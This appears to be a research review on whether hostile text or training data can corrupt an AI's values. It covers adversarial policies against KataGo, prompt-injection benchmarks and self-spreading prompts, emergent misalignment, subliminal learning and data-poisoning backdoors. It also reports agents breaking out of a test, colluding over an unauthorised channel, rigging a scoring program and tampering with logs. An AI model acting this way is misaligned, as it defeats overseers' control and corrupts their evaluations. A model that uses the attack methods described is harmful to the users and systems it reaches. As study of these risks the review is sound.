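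*A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a philosophy paper, makes the more basic objection that an agent abandoning its goal never fails to pursue a goal it has. The agent pursues the goal until the change, and afterwards the goal is no longer its own. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic replied with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. The critic argues that Marian is irrational if she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall when she makes a choice that will prevent one.

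Much of this dispute depends on how an agent scores the future. Suppose an agent makes 10 paperclips a day and expects to work for 100 days. It receives a message offering to turn it into an agent that bakes 10 cakes a day. If it scores every day by its present goal, refusing is worth 1,000 and accepting is worth 0, so it refuses. If it scores each day by the goal it will have on that day, both options are worth 1,000 and it has no reason to refuse. It would then accept any offer of a goal it could satisfy a million times a day, such as counting. In the discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a commenter cites a result by Everitt and colleagues that an agent resists change if it evaluates the future by its current goal, as in the first case.

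One of the paper's authors replied that keeping a goal is usually useful for achieving it, and that the paper denies only that rationality requires keeping it. Even this modest claim means that goal-content integrity depends on the agent's design, so developers can't assume that every intelligent system will have it.

### Wanting to keep a goal and being able to

An AI with the strongest possible motive to protect its values might still fail, because wanting to protect them doesn't enable it to identify which sentence in a long message is dangerous.

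*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, the FAR.AI article that described the defeat of a superhuman Go program, raises the possibility that even superintelligent systems will stay exploitable. Progress in machine learning tends to help attackers as well as defenders, so a system in 2040 would probably withstand attacks from 2020 but would also face newer ones. Human-level intelligence is evidently not enough to prevent manipulation, since cults have persuaded people to give up their possessions, their liberty and sometimes their lives, even though humans evolved among others who tried to manipulate them. Making a system more robust also seems to reduce its performance. One image classifier with state-of-the-art protection in 2022 identified 84% of ordinary images correctly, a level that unprotected systems had reached four years earlier.

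In March 2023, FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that somebody would solve the problem before transformative AI (AI that changes the world economy on a huge scale) arrives, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. These subjective estimates imply an 80% chance that the first transformative systems will be exploitable, even by FAR.AI's lenient standard.

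Cryptography is FAR.AI's best example of defenders winning. Codebreakers kept pace with codemakers for decades. A widely used cipher introduced in 1975 had been broken by 1999, but its successor, adopted in 2001, has survived intense study. If AI security follows the same path, attackers will eventually run out of ideas. However, mathematicians can state exactly what a cipher must do, which is to stop anyone without the key from reading the text. An AI that reads messages should be persuaded by good arguments and not by bad ones, and nobody can state that requirement exactly. The comparison is more encouraging for an agent with a fixed goal, because it can safely ignore every argument about what to want.

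FAR.AI is less worried about an exploitable AI with good values if the AI can find and repair its own weaknesses. That is reasonable if the attack only hijacks the AI temporarily, since the AI will want to repair the damage afterward. But an AI with corrupted values would see nothing to repair, and would defend its new goal as strongly as it had defended the old one.

The order of events therefore matters a lot. FAR.AI compares the years before an AI can protect itself to a childhood, and suggests training it on a network with no outside connection. Omohundro's lecture gives another reason for care in this period. Programmers may at first leave a system's goals implicit in a complicated algorithm, and the system will then have to work out its goals before it can safely modify itself. A message it reads while working out its goals might influence the answer, when it has no explicit goal to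 protect.

### How much robustness safety requires

Carlsmith doubts that an AI's motivations have to survive every possible input. He requires the AI to behave safely on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, meaning those that give it a real option to go rogue, for example by resisting shutdown or seizing power. He is mainly answering the argument that AIs will have strange, inhuman motives that happened to work in training and will lead to disaster elsewhere.

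Carlsmith compares an AI's concept of honesty with an image classifier's concept of a cat. Classifiers make mistakes on doctored pictures that would fool no human, which shows that they don't recognise cats the way we do, but they still do well on most new photographs. An AI might similarly be guided by a concept Carlsmith calls "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout the AI's training but differs from it in some odd cases. The difference is harmless if those cases never come up, or if the AI behaves strangely in them but not catastrophically.

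Carlsmith also thinks that errors matter less in some motives than in others. An AI that reshapes the world to maximise a slightly wrong value will search out the cases where that value is wrong, whereas an AI that only uses honesty to reject dishonest options doesn't search as hard for cases where its concept of honesty fails. He compares this to the difference between recognising an unusual cat and creating the most cat-like image possible.

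This is less reassuring when a hostile sender is involved, because the sender can search for inputs where honesty and schmonesty differ, even though the filter doesn't. Suppose they differ on one input in a billion. An AI that handles a million ordinary inputs has a 0.1% chance of receiving one where they differ. If an attacker can find such an input and send it, the chance is close to 100%. Carlsmith's standard still applies, since it covers whatever inputs the AI actually receives, but it is much harder to meet when an attacker chooses some of them.

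His framework also suggests a defence that doesn't require improving the AI's motives. An input is dangerous only if it gives the AI a chance to do serious harm, so developers can restrict what the AI can do while it reads. An AI that translates alien text with no network access and no money has fewer ways to do serious harm than one that also runs the power grid, though anyone reading its translation would still have to be careful.

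### A sender who has never seen the receiver

An attacker needs some way to search for the one bad input in a billion. FAR.AI distinguishes three levels of access. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the system's weights and source code. In a gray-box attack, he can send the system inputs and see how it responds. In a black-box attack, he has only general knowledge of how such systems work. An alien sender would usually have even less, because it might not know that the receiver is a neural network, or that a receiver exists.

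FAR.AI warns against relying on an attacker's ignorance. Many of researchers' black-box attacks have worked without any practice on the target, and an attack that FAR.AI developed on one Go program won about 3% of its games against two others. But those researchers knew what kind of system they were attacking, and the Go programs had all learned the same game in similar ways. These attacks are good evidence of what a criminal could do to a rival's model, but much weaker evidence of what a civilisation that has never heard of Earth could do.

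Translation should also destroy many attacks. Some hostile texts depend on an exact string of characters that looks like nonsense to a person. An alien message would reach a language model either as raw data in a format the receivers chose or as a translation in words they chose, so the sender wouldn't control the exact string. Only the meaning survives translation, so a blind sender would have to rely on arguments, offers, threats and lies.

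A sender who guessed at random would be unlikely to corrupt a receiver, even with many attempts. At Turchin's 100 bits a second, a year of transmission could carry about 400,000 texts of 1,000 characters each. If one such text in a billion would corrupt a given receiver, the chance that the year's transmission included one would be about 0.04%. The one-in-a-billion rate is only an illustration. A skilled sender would do better than random guessing, but the receivers would probably become suspicious long before the last text.

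The sender's best hope is to use something that nearly all agents have in common. Besides goal-content integrity, Omohundro and Bostrom predict that nearly any agent will want to survive and acquire resources. So a sender who knew nothing about the receiver's goal could still guess that it would be interested in a better power source or a warning about an approaching danger, as the chess robot would be.

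A value learner is harder for a blind sender to corrupt than for a criminal, because the blind sender doesn't know who the learner's makers are or how they write, and so can't forge a message from them. What an alien says about the makers' wishes should hardly affect the learner. An agent that wants to know what is good, whoever says it, lacks this protection. An argument about ethics might make sense to any mind that can follow it, and the sender could have spent a million years improving it on other minds. No one knows whether an argument that corrupts one kind of mind would also corrupt a very different kind.

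A sender that cannot observe the receiver could include a program that studies the receiver and adapts the message to it. But the receiver would have to run the program, and an AI that only reads messages can refuse to do so.

A broadcaster may not need to succeed with any particular receiver. If it reached a million civilisations and corrupted one AI in 10,000, it would convert a hundred AIs, while each receiver would face a risk of only 0.01%.

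## What happens when present AI systems meet hostile input

Attackers in published experiments can usually practise on the system they mean to attack, an advantage that a distant civilisation lacks. The most thorough experiments use the board game Go, in which players capture each other's stones by surrounding them. The program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016, and the best programs have pulled further ahead of humans since. If more capable systems were also more robust, these programs should be very hard to trick.

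### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

KataGo, the program that lost 97% of its games to a specially trained opponent, has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who will win. It improves on these first guesses by searching through possible future moves. Each step of this search is called a "visit", and a few thousand visits per move make KataGo much stronger than any human.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained the opponent by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo and learn only from its own side of each game. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. It had no access to the network's weights but could query the network without limit. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and faced stronger ones as it improved.

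Training the first attacker took only 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result was still open, and the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games. But a second attacker, trained against the repaired program, found a different weakness: it could get KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. In these games, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often falls only one move before the capture.

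More search makes KataGo harder to beat, but the second attacker still wins most games. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, 82% at one million visits and 72% at ten million. The two higher settings were tested with only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be chance. Using about 2,400 times as much search lowered the attacker's win rate by about 25 percentage points, and at ten million visits a single move takes more than an hour on a good home computer.

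The attacker is a poor Go player that human amateurs can beat. It beats KataGo only by steering the game into positions that KataGo misjudges. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the attacker's games and then won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

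This is a false belief like the one in the hospital example, but it comes from KataGo's own weights. Nobody lied to KataGo, since both players can see the whole board.

### The repairs that failed

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions with such rings. The old attacker soon lost all 50 of its games against a new version that used 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of its games against the same version when that version used 4,096 visits per move, still by capturing rings.

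Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three possible fixes for the problem. They examined later versions of KataGo that had trained on many more of these positions. They also ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for new tricks and KataGo trained against each one. Finally, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

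| Repair | Visits per move | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passing | 4,096 | 96% |
| Practice on ring positions, up to May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, up to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, up to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

After the nine rounds, the repaired KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the earlier attackers. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of KataGo's computing power, won 81% of games at 512 visits. Most of the successful attacks still used rings, with differences in shape that a human would hardly notice. One used a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games at 512 visits against the version from December 2023.

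The repairs did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and further training did not help it. Tseng and colleagues think that practice against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect KataGo fully. The obstacle is that finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to defend against them.

A later design mixes the two types of network. Ju, Wu and colleagues report in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* that it reduced the attack's success rate from 70% to 24% on 24 games that Wang and colleagues supplied. That is encouraging, but those games came from an existing attacker, and every repair in the table also did well against existing attackers. The important test would be to train a new attacker against this design.

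In Go Magic's undated interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of positions it used to get wrong, but he calls the underlying problem "still unsolved". A ring can be combined with so many other features of a position that no set of examples covers them all. Humans usually grasp the idea after a few examples, whereas the network seems to need examples of nearly every variation.

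In July 2026 the world's top-ranked human player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo in two games out of three, as The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reported. He started each game with a two-stone advantage, and many experts had thought even one win would be a success. The newspaper describes him playing calmly for territory in the deciding game, not setting a trap, so the match is evidence about KataGo's ordinary strength. Shin needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo by good play, while in the earlier experiment a weaker player who knew its blind spot could give it nine stones and still win.

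Go should be an easy case for defenders. The attacker can only place stones or pass, the program trains entirely by playing against an opponent, and its skill far exceeds any human's. The results therefore show that great capability isn't enough to make a system robust, although it can help, as more search clearly did. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. A program that has only played against itself may never have faced an opponent whose bad moves exploit its weaknesses, while a language model has at least been trained on the writing of millions of people.

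### Injected instructions

Prompt injection works on a language model that reads documents and uses tools on somebody's behalf. Researchers usually measure it by giving an agent an ordinary task, hiding a second task in the material it has to read, and checking whether it carries out the hidden one. *Large Language Model Agent* (2025) describes AgentDojo, a widely used test with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security cases. *PIPETTE* (2026) defines the attack success rate as the fraction of attacked runs in which the attacker's task was completed, judging by the record of what the agent did.

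This test measures only hijacking, because it ends when the agent's run ends. Its success rate is therefore no evidence of whether the agent's values have changed or whether slower kinds of influence could change them.

The rate also depends heavily on how hard the attacker tried. An agent that resists every injection on a fixed list may still fail against an attacker that adapts. One version of KataGo beat its old attacker, but Tseng and colleagues trained that attacker further and raised its win rate from 0% to 92%. *PIPETTE* therefore assumes a much stronger attacker, who knows how the agent is built and which defence it uses, and can query it repeatedly and watch the results. When a developer reports a low injection rate for a new model, the first thing to check is whether the attackers could adapt in this way.

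*AutoDojo* (2026) tests defences against attacks that adapt to them. Its program rewords an injection, keeping the meaning, until a version gets past the defence. If the defenders train their detector on those rewordings, the program starts again against the improved detector. The paper argues that defences which look for malicious text are in a weak position because the attacker can always respond to the latest defence.

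The defences that did best in *AutoDojo*'s tests, CaMeL and ROPE, restrict where the details of an action may come from rather than trying to recognise hostile text. In the hospital example, such a rule might allow the supply AI to take a delivery address only from the hospital's own directory. An outside file could still contain a persuasive argument for using the warehouse, but the AI couldn't take the warehouse's address from that file. The protection covers only the details that the rules restrict, so if the AI is allowed to take quantities from outside files, a false quantity would still get through.

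*AutoDojo* reports results from single runs because each full evaluation is expensive. As the paper notes, one successful attack is enough to show that a defence can be broken, but single runs make small differences between the defences unreliable.

Even a very low attack success rate offers limited protection to an agent that reads a great deal. Suppose a defence stops 99.5% of injections and the agent reads 300 different ones planted by an attacker. If each has an independent chance of working, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78%. The chances are not in fact independent, since a defence that stops one wording will often stop similar ones, so the true figure could be much lower. An attacker who can see which attempts fail could raise it again.

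### Attacks that carry over to other systems

An attacker who can't practise on the target may be able to practise on a similar system. The Go attacker trained only on KataGo won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. It also won 2.5% against the vision transformer, which had a different kind of network. These rates are low, but the attacker loses to amateurs, so it should never win a game against such programs.

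The same trick transferred to other programs much better when humans played it. The Go expert beat Leela Zero as well as KataGo, and other people have used the trick to beat ELF OpenGo and two more programs. This is probably because the automated attacker still chose its moves as if every opponent would play like KataGo, while a human who understood the weakness could adapt to each opponent. The programs shared a general weakness in judging rings of stones, but the exact sequence of moves that exploited it differed between programs.

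This distinction probably applies to language models too. Some attacks use a meaningless string of characters, which researchers refine by calculating how each small change would affect the model's reply. That method is hard to use on an agent because, as *PIPETTE* notes, an agent alternates between writing text and using tools, and the calculation can't pass through a tool. A plausible lie doesn't require this calculation and can be reworded for each model. The fund-management experiment by Menon and colleagues is modest evidence that meaningful text can work across models, since one model's transcript led some of the others astray, though not all.

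This makes public models useful practice targets for an attacker on Earth. Wang and colleagues suggest that someone could develop an attack on an open system and then use it on a closed one. The blind sender discussed earlier has no similar system to practise on, unless minds everywhere share a weakness as general as the one about rings.

### Long conversations and bad examples

Text can also change how a model behaves without giving it instructions. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) tested this by comparing models' opinions before and after they had talked or read at length. GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussing moral dilemmas and safety questions. Grok 4's political views shifted by 27.2% after it read texts arguing for the opposite position. The researchers also gave models tasks in which the choice of tool implied a particular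 belief, and the models' choices shifted in line with their stated opinions.

The second test matters more than the first, because a model may say it agrees just to be agreeable. A model that also picks different tools has changed in a way that could affect its work. Percentages like these still need to be compared with how much a model's answers vary when nobody has tried to influence it. They also cover questions on which thoughtful people disagree, so a shift isn't necessarily for the worse.

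Menon and colleagues found that models mostly kept to their orders through 30 steps of pressure, which seems to conflict with these results, but their models had an explicit goal to return to. A model asked for its opinion on a moral dilemma has no such goal, and its developers may have wanted it to consider arguments. An AI's assigned goals may therefore be harder to change than its general outlook, which would be a concern if it relies on that outlook whenever its instructions don't cover a case.

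Examples may be more effective than arguments. Afonin and colleagues, cited in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), report that examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour in a model's context can make it broadly misaligned, so that it also behaves badly on unrelated matters. Researchers have found the same effect when they train models on such examples.

One plausible explanation is that a context full of careless or malicious answers leads the model to adopt a careless or malicious character, whatever the subject. The examples would then be hostile messages that are particularly hard to filter, because they contain no commands and each one may look like just a poor answer.

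Neither study shows value corruption as defined here, because the change comes from text that the model can still read. The shifted opinions are closest to the false belief in the hospital example, though moral opinions can't be corrected just by supplying the facts. The bad examples produce something like a hijacking, except that the model isn't following any particular person's orders.

### Messages that get themselves passed on

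Agents increasingly read what other agents write, so a hostile text could spread among them if it induced each reader to repeat it. Researchers were building such self-copying prompts by 2024. *Large Language Model Agent* describes GIGA, a method that searches for inputs that agents in a group will pass on to one another over many rounds and in many contexts. Each agent that repeats the text has been hijacked, but the text can reach all of them without changing any agent's values.

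Whether the text spreads depends on how many new cases each case causes on average, as with Turchin's infected civilisations. Suppose a hijacked agent sends the text to five others before somebody restarts it, and each has a 30% chance of obeying and passing it on. Each case causes 1.5 more on average, and the outbreak can grow until it runs out of agents. If a defence cuts the chance to 15%, each case causes 0.75 more, and an outbreak that begins with one agent reaches an average of 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 agents, including the first.

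So a defence that fails fairly often can still stop an epidemic, although it would be a poor defence for a single agent with valuable secrets. The same calculation shows why some defences may disappoint. The survey cites work by Chern and colleagues in which agents that debate one another become less susceptible to attack, but debate requires more messages. If it halved each message's chance of success and doubled the number of messages, the attack would spread just as fast as before.

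Using several different models in one system should help, since a text that hijacks one may fail on another. It helps less if the text depends on a weakness they share, as the ring trick did.

### Personas that spread through people

In September 2025 Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* described a case in which humans seemed to do the copying. Lopez looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts on Reddit and a few other websites, at first to find out what chatbots were doing with users who had developed delusions. Many of the accounts belonged to people who posted on behalf of chatbot characters that claimed to be sentient. Lopez called these characters "Spiral Personas" because of their quasi-religious interest in spirals and recursion.

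According to Lopez, these characters persuade their users to do things that serve the characters' interests, such as "awakening" more of them. *Persona Parasitology*, a later article about the same cases, uses the terms "seeds" and "spores" for the texts that carry a character from one conversation to another. A user posts such a text, a stranger pastes it into a new chat, and a similar character appears. Lopez thinks most of these relationships are parasitic, but that many are fairly harmless and psychosis is the exception.

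The posts are real, but they are weak evidence that the characters cause their own spread. Lopez went looking for unusual accounts, so the collection gives little indication of how common they are. It also can't show how many people pasted in one of the texts and got an ordinary reply. Similar characters could appear in separate conversations without any copying, because people with similar interests ask similar models similar questions.

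A reader commenting on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* asked what the users themselves believed. If they think the AI characters are conscious beings in danger, they may see the copying as humanitarian aid. The reader called this misguided altruism and doubted that it resembled parasitism. The two descriptions may be compatible, since a text that gets people to copy it by arousing pity will spread whether or not anything intended it to. But the users' motives affect what would stop the copying, because people who act out of compassion might stop if they learned how the characters arise.

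*Persona Parasitology* asks what the comparison with parasites predicts. Researchers could test the most basic prediction, that the supposed seeds spread Spiral Personas to new chats, by pasting the seeds into some chats and equally long, equally mystical texts by human writers into others. People who didn't know which chats had received the seeds would then look for Spiral Personas. If the seeds produced no more of them than the other texts did, the idea of spreading would lose most of its support.

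If Lopez is right, the chatbots show something like hijacking, in which text in the conversation brings out a character that their developers didn't intend. Nothing in the account suggests that the underlying models changed, and any lasting changes were in the users.

### OpenAI's agents and their message board

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security problems broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying how the agents had behaved. Greenblatt (2026) summarises their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, communicated through an unauthorised channel. Within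 four hours they had a method of cheating that worked on every problem in the test. They then worked together for several days to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

These messages between AIs clearly affected what the agents did. Together the agents managed a project that would have been much harder for any of them alone. It is less clear that the messages changed what any agent wanted, since all the agents were working on the same test and had the same reason to want a high score. An agent that already meant to cheat and then read about a better way to cheat has gained a new, true belief.

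To show that the messages changed the agents' aims, investigators would need to find agents that were solving the problems honestly, read the messages, and then began to cheat. They would also need to give those agents new work without access to the board and see whether they kept cheating. Agents that stopped may only have been following the others' lead for a while, which would be hijacking. Some evidence suggests that the tendency to cheat didn't come from the board. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's claims that agents at Anthropic have also escaped from their test environments to cheat and that it has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

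Reading the messages was not enough to recruit every copy. The investigators quote an agent that noticed another agent's malicious uploads, suspected that the other agent was trying to reach hidden records, and refused to take part. We can't tell from one refusal how the rest would have behaved without the messages.

The agents' motives are still uncertain. According to The Decoder, OpenAI first reported that the agents had broken in to steal the test solutions, whereas Greenblatt emphasises their efforts to deceive the scoring program. METR has asked for further investigations into what drives such behaviour and how training produces it. The investigators also depended on OpenAI for access. METR says that OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes otherwise (reproduced in beSpacific, 2026), but a reader on LessWrong criticised the terms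 as extremely restrictive.

### What a fresh start removes

If nobody has changed a language model's weights, clearing its context removes the hostile message's effect on its behavior. This follows from how such models work. It applies to injected instructions, shifted opinions, bad examples and Spiral Personas, and it is the main reason to describe all of these as something less than value corruption.

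In practice, it is hard to make sure the context is empty. Suppose the hospital's staff restart the supply AI after an injection. If it kept notes, the attacker's instruction may still be in them. It may also have emailed the instruction to a purchasing AI, which will send it back the next day. In the Hugging Face case, a new agent with no history of its own could have learned the whole cheating method from the message board. With Spiral Personas, the user may deliberately paste the character back in.

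| Where the influence is stored | Does clearing the conversation remove it? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation itself | Yes | Nothing |
| The agent's own notes | No | Delete or restore the notes |
| Other agents or a shared board | No | Reset them all together |
| A user who brings the text back | No | Persuade the user to stop |
| The model's weights | No | Restore an earlier version or retrain |

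A restart also leaves the original weakness in place. KataGo starts every game with no memory of the last one, as a fresh copy would, and it still lost 97% of its games to the same trick. An attacker who has found a text that works can reuse it on every new copy until someone changes the model or blocks the text.

Resetting everything also erases what the agent has legitimately learned about its job. The hospital might prefer to restore the notes from the day before the attack, but it could do that safely only if it knew when the attack began. A gradual shift in the AI's opinions over months of reading is harder to date than a sudden diversion of antibiotics, so the staff might restore notes that had already begun to change.

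A good test would measure an agent's choices before it reads a message, while the message is still in its context, and after a restart that keeps its notes. A change that appeared only in the second measurement would be temporary. If the change was still there in the third, that would show it depended on the notes, and the testers could confirm this by deleting them. If it remained even then, they would have to look for it in the weights, which could have changed only if someone had trained the agent on its experiences.

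## Corruption through training data and human overseers

Unlike reading, training changes an AI's weights. Developers show the model a text, measure how badly it predicted the next words, and calculate whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have improved the prediction. They adjust all the weights a little in that direction and repeat the process with the next text. The changes carry over into every copy of the model and every new conversation.

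Developers also fine-tune finished models, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples. Many use a cheap method called LoRA, which Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe with a short formula:

*W = W₀ + (α/r) BA*

Here *W₀*, one of the model's original grids of weights, stays fixed. Training changes only the correction *BA*, the product of two thin grids. The "rank" *r* is the length of their short side, and *α* scales the correction. A grid with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16.8 million weights, while a correction of rank 8 has only 65,536 adjustable numbers, or 0.4% as many. Developers who keep the correction in a separate file can remove it completely, but they can't remove the effect of a hostile text in the original training data this way, because that training adjusted all the weights together.

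An AI could be trained on an alien message without anyone deciding to do so. Under the IAA's 2026 declaration, the discoverers would publish the content, and developers who gather text from the web would probably collect it. A rule against running unknown programs would not prevent this.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training a model to misbehave in one narrow way can make it misbehave in many others. In their best-known case, models fine-tuned to write insecure code became broadly misaligned. Turner and colleagues later found this effect, called emergent misalignment, in models of several families and sizes.

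In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on risky financial data. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7%, and the model's score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. They then tried to reverse the damage by "steering", which means pushing the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it answers, in this case the direction that had corresponded to honesty in the original model. Depending on the version of the method, the honesty score rose to 79.4% or 74.6%, higher than before the fine-tuning, but 24.2% or 20.8% of answers were still misaligned. The fine-tuned model had apparently kept its internal representation of honesty but acted on it less.

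It isn't obvious why the damage spreads, since a model could in principle learn bad financial advice and nothing else. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for training schedules that would teach a model the narrow task equally well but leave it better behaved elsewhere, and found no strong examples. They also found that training changed the model's internal activity on unrelated questions in ways that overlapped substantially with the change on the training material. The misbehaviour was uneven, however, and the model's activity before the bad training partly predicted which answers would go wrong.

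One explanation is that the model adopts a bad character, as it may when its context contains bad examples. A harmless case supports this. When Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on outdated bird names from the 19th century, the models sometimes behaved as if they were living in that century.

Emergent misalignment comes much closer to value corruption than anything in the experiments on reading. The change lasts, the AI's makers would have rejected it, and it appears when no hostile text is in the context. But it is undirected, which makes it more useful for sabotage than for theft. If an attacker slipped bad financial advice into the training data of the hospital's supply AI, the AI might lie to the nurses or order the wrong drugs, but it would have no particular reason to favour the attacker's warehouse.

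One defence, called inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that the exercise calls for the bad behaviour, so that it has less reason to generalise the behaviour to other situations. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) counts this method and steering among the best defences available. However, developers can only label bad examples this way if they know which ones are bad.

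### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

In July 2025 Cloud and colleagues described a case in which even careful screening of training data fails, which they called subliminal learning. Nief and colleagues, who repeated the experiment, describe how researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but when asked for its favourite animal, it names the cat far more often than it did before the fine-tuning.

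A toy model with two weights, *a* and *b*, helps explain this. Its answer to number questions is *a* + *b*, and its fondness for cats is *b*. The student starts with both weights at 0, while the cat-loving teacher has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. On number questions, the teacher answers 1 and the student answers 0. Training on the teacher's answers raises the student's two weights equally until they add up to 1, so both end at 0.5. The student's fondness for cats has risen from 0 to 0.5, although it trained only on numbers. If a second student's fondness for cats depended instead on a third weight that didn't affect its number answers, the same training would leave that fondness unchanged.

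Cloud and colleagues proved a more general result of this kind for a student that starts from the same weights as its teacher, and found little transfer between models with different origins. Later researchers dispute how robust and general the effect is. Nief and colleagues conclude that it is a fragile product of LoRA, because it was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the standard instructions at the start of a conversation. In one test, a student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers with the same instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% without them.

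*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion on several points. It reports that the effect does not require LoRA, and that the teacher and student need not share starting weights, training data, size or design. Its experiments used models that had not yet had assistant training, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Three other papers from 2026 directly measured transfer between different models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* trained two students on the same one million lists of numbers from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* tested whether preferences for cats, dogs and tigers transferred in both directions between Qwen and OLMo, a model from another laboratory. *Beyond Owls* trained students on ordinary answers from a teacher that was unusually good at counting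 letters, to see whether they would learn this skill.

| Test | Teacher and student | Student's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the cat (*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*) | Qwen to Qwen | 57–80% | – |
| Naming the cat (*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*) | Qwen to Llama | A few percent | 0 of 1,000 answers before training |
| Naming the cat (*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*) | Qwen to OLMo | 1.7% | 1.5% before training |
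| Naming the cat (*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*) | OLMo to Qwen | 1.2% | 2.0% before training |
| Counting letters correctly (*Beyond Owls*) | Qwen to Nemotron | 9.5% | 9.3% with an ordinary teacher |

A shared base model therefore doesn't seem strictly necessary, but it makes an enormous difference when the material is a list of numbers. According to work by Shah and colleagues, cited in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, ordinary language carries traits to a different model more easily than numbers do.

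An alien sender would be in a far worse position than any of these teachers. It would have no copy of the receiver's model, and its own AI, unlike all the models in the table, would never have trained on human writing. Subliminal learning is therefore a poor way for a distant civilisation to hide its values in a star catalogue. It suits an attacker on Earth much better, because they can download an open model, give it a trait, and publish its output for others who build on the same model. A developer could also pass on a trait by accident when training a new model on an older one's answers.

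### Two hundred and fifty documents

Attackers who poison training data control only a tiny part of it. Researchers used to assume that attackers would need to control a fixed percentage, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

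The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random word fragments. The aim was to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains the trigger. A successfully poisoned model would produce gibberish after the trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

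Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to corrupt models of every size they tested, though 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier work had assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1%, or about 155,000 documents of the same length for that model. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

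These backdoors are lasting changes in the weights, but they are narrow. A model that produces gibberish after one phrase hasn't acquired a new aim. The backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests is more worrying, because it overrides a refusal the developers trained in, and ordinary tests would miss it unless they included the trigger. Further training on clean data gradually weakened another backdoor, which switched the model from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from the original training would survive the safety training that commercial models go through, and earlier studies have produced conflicting results.

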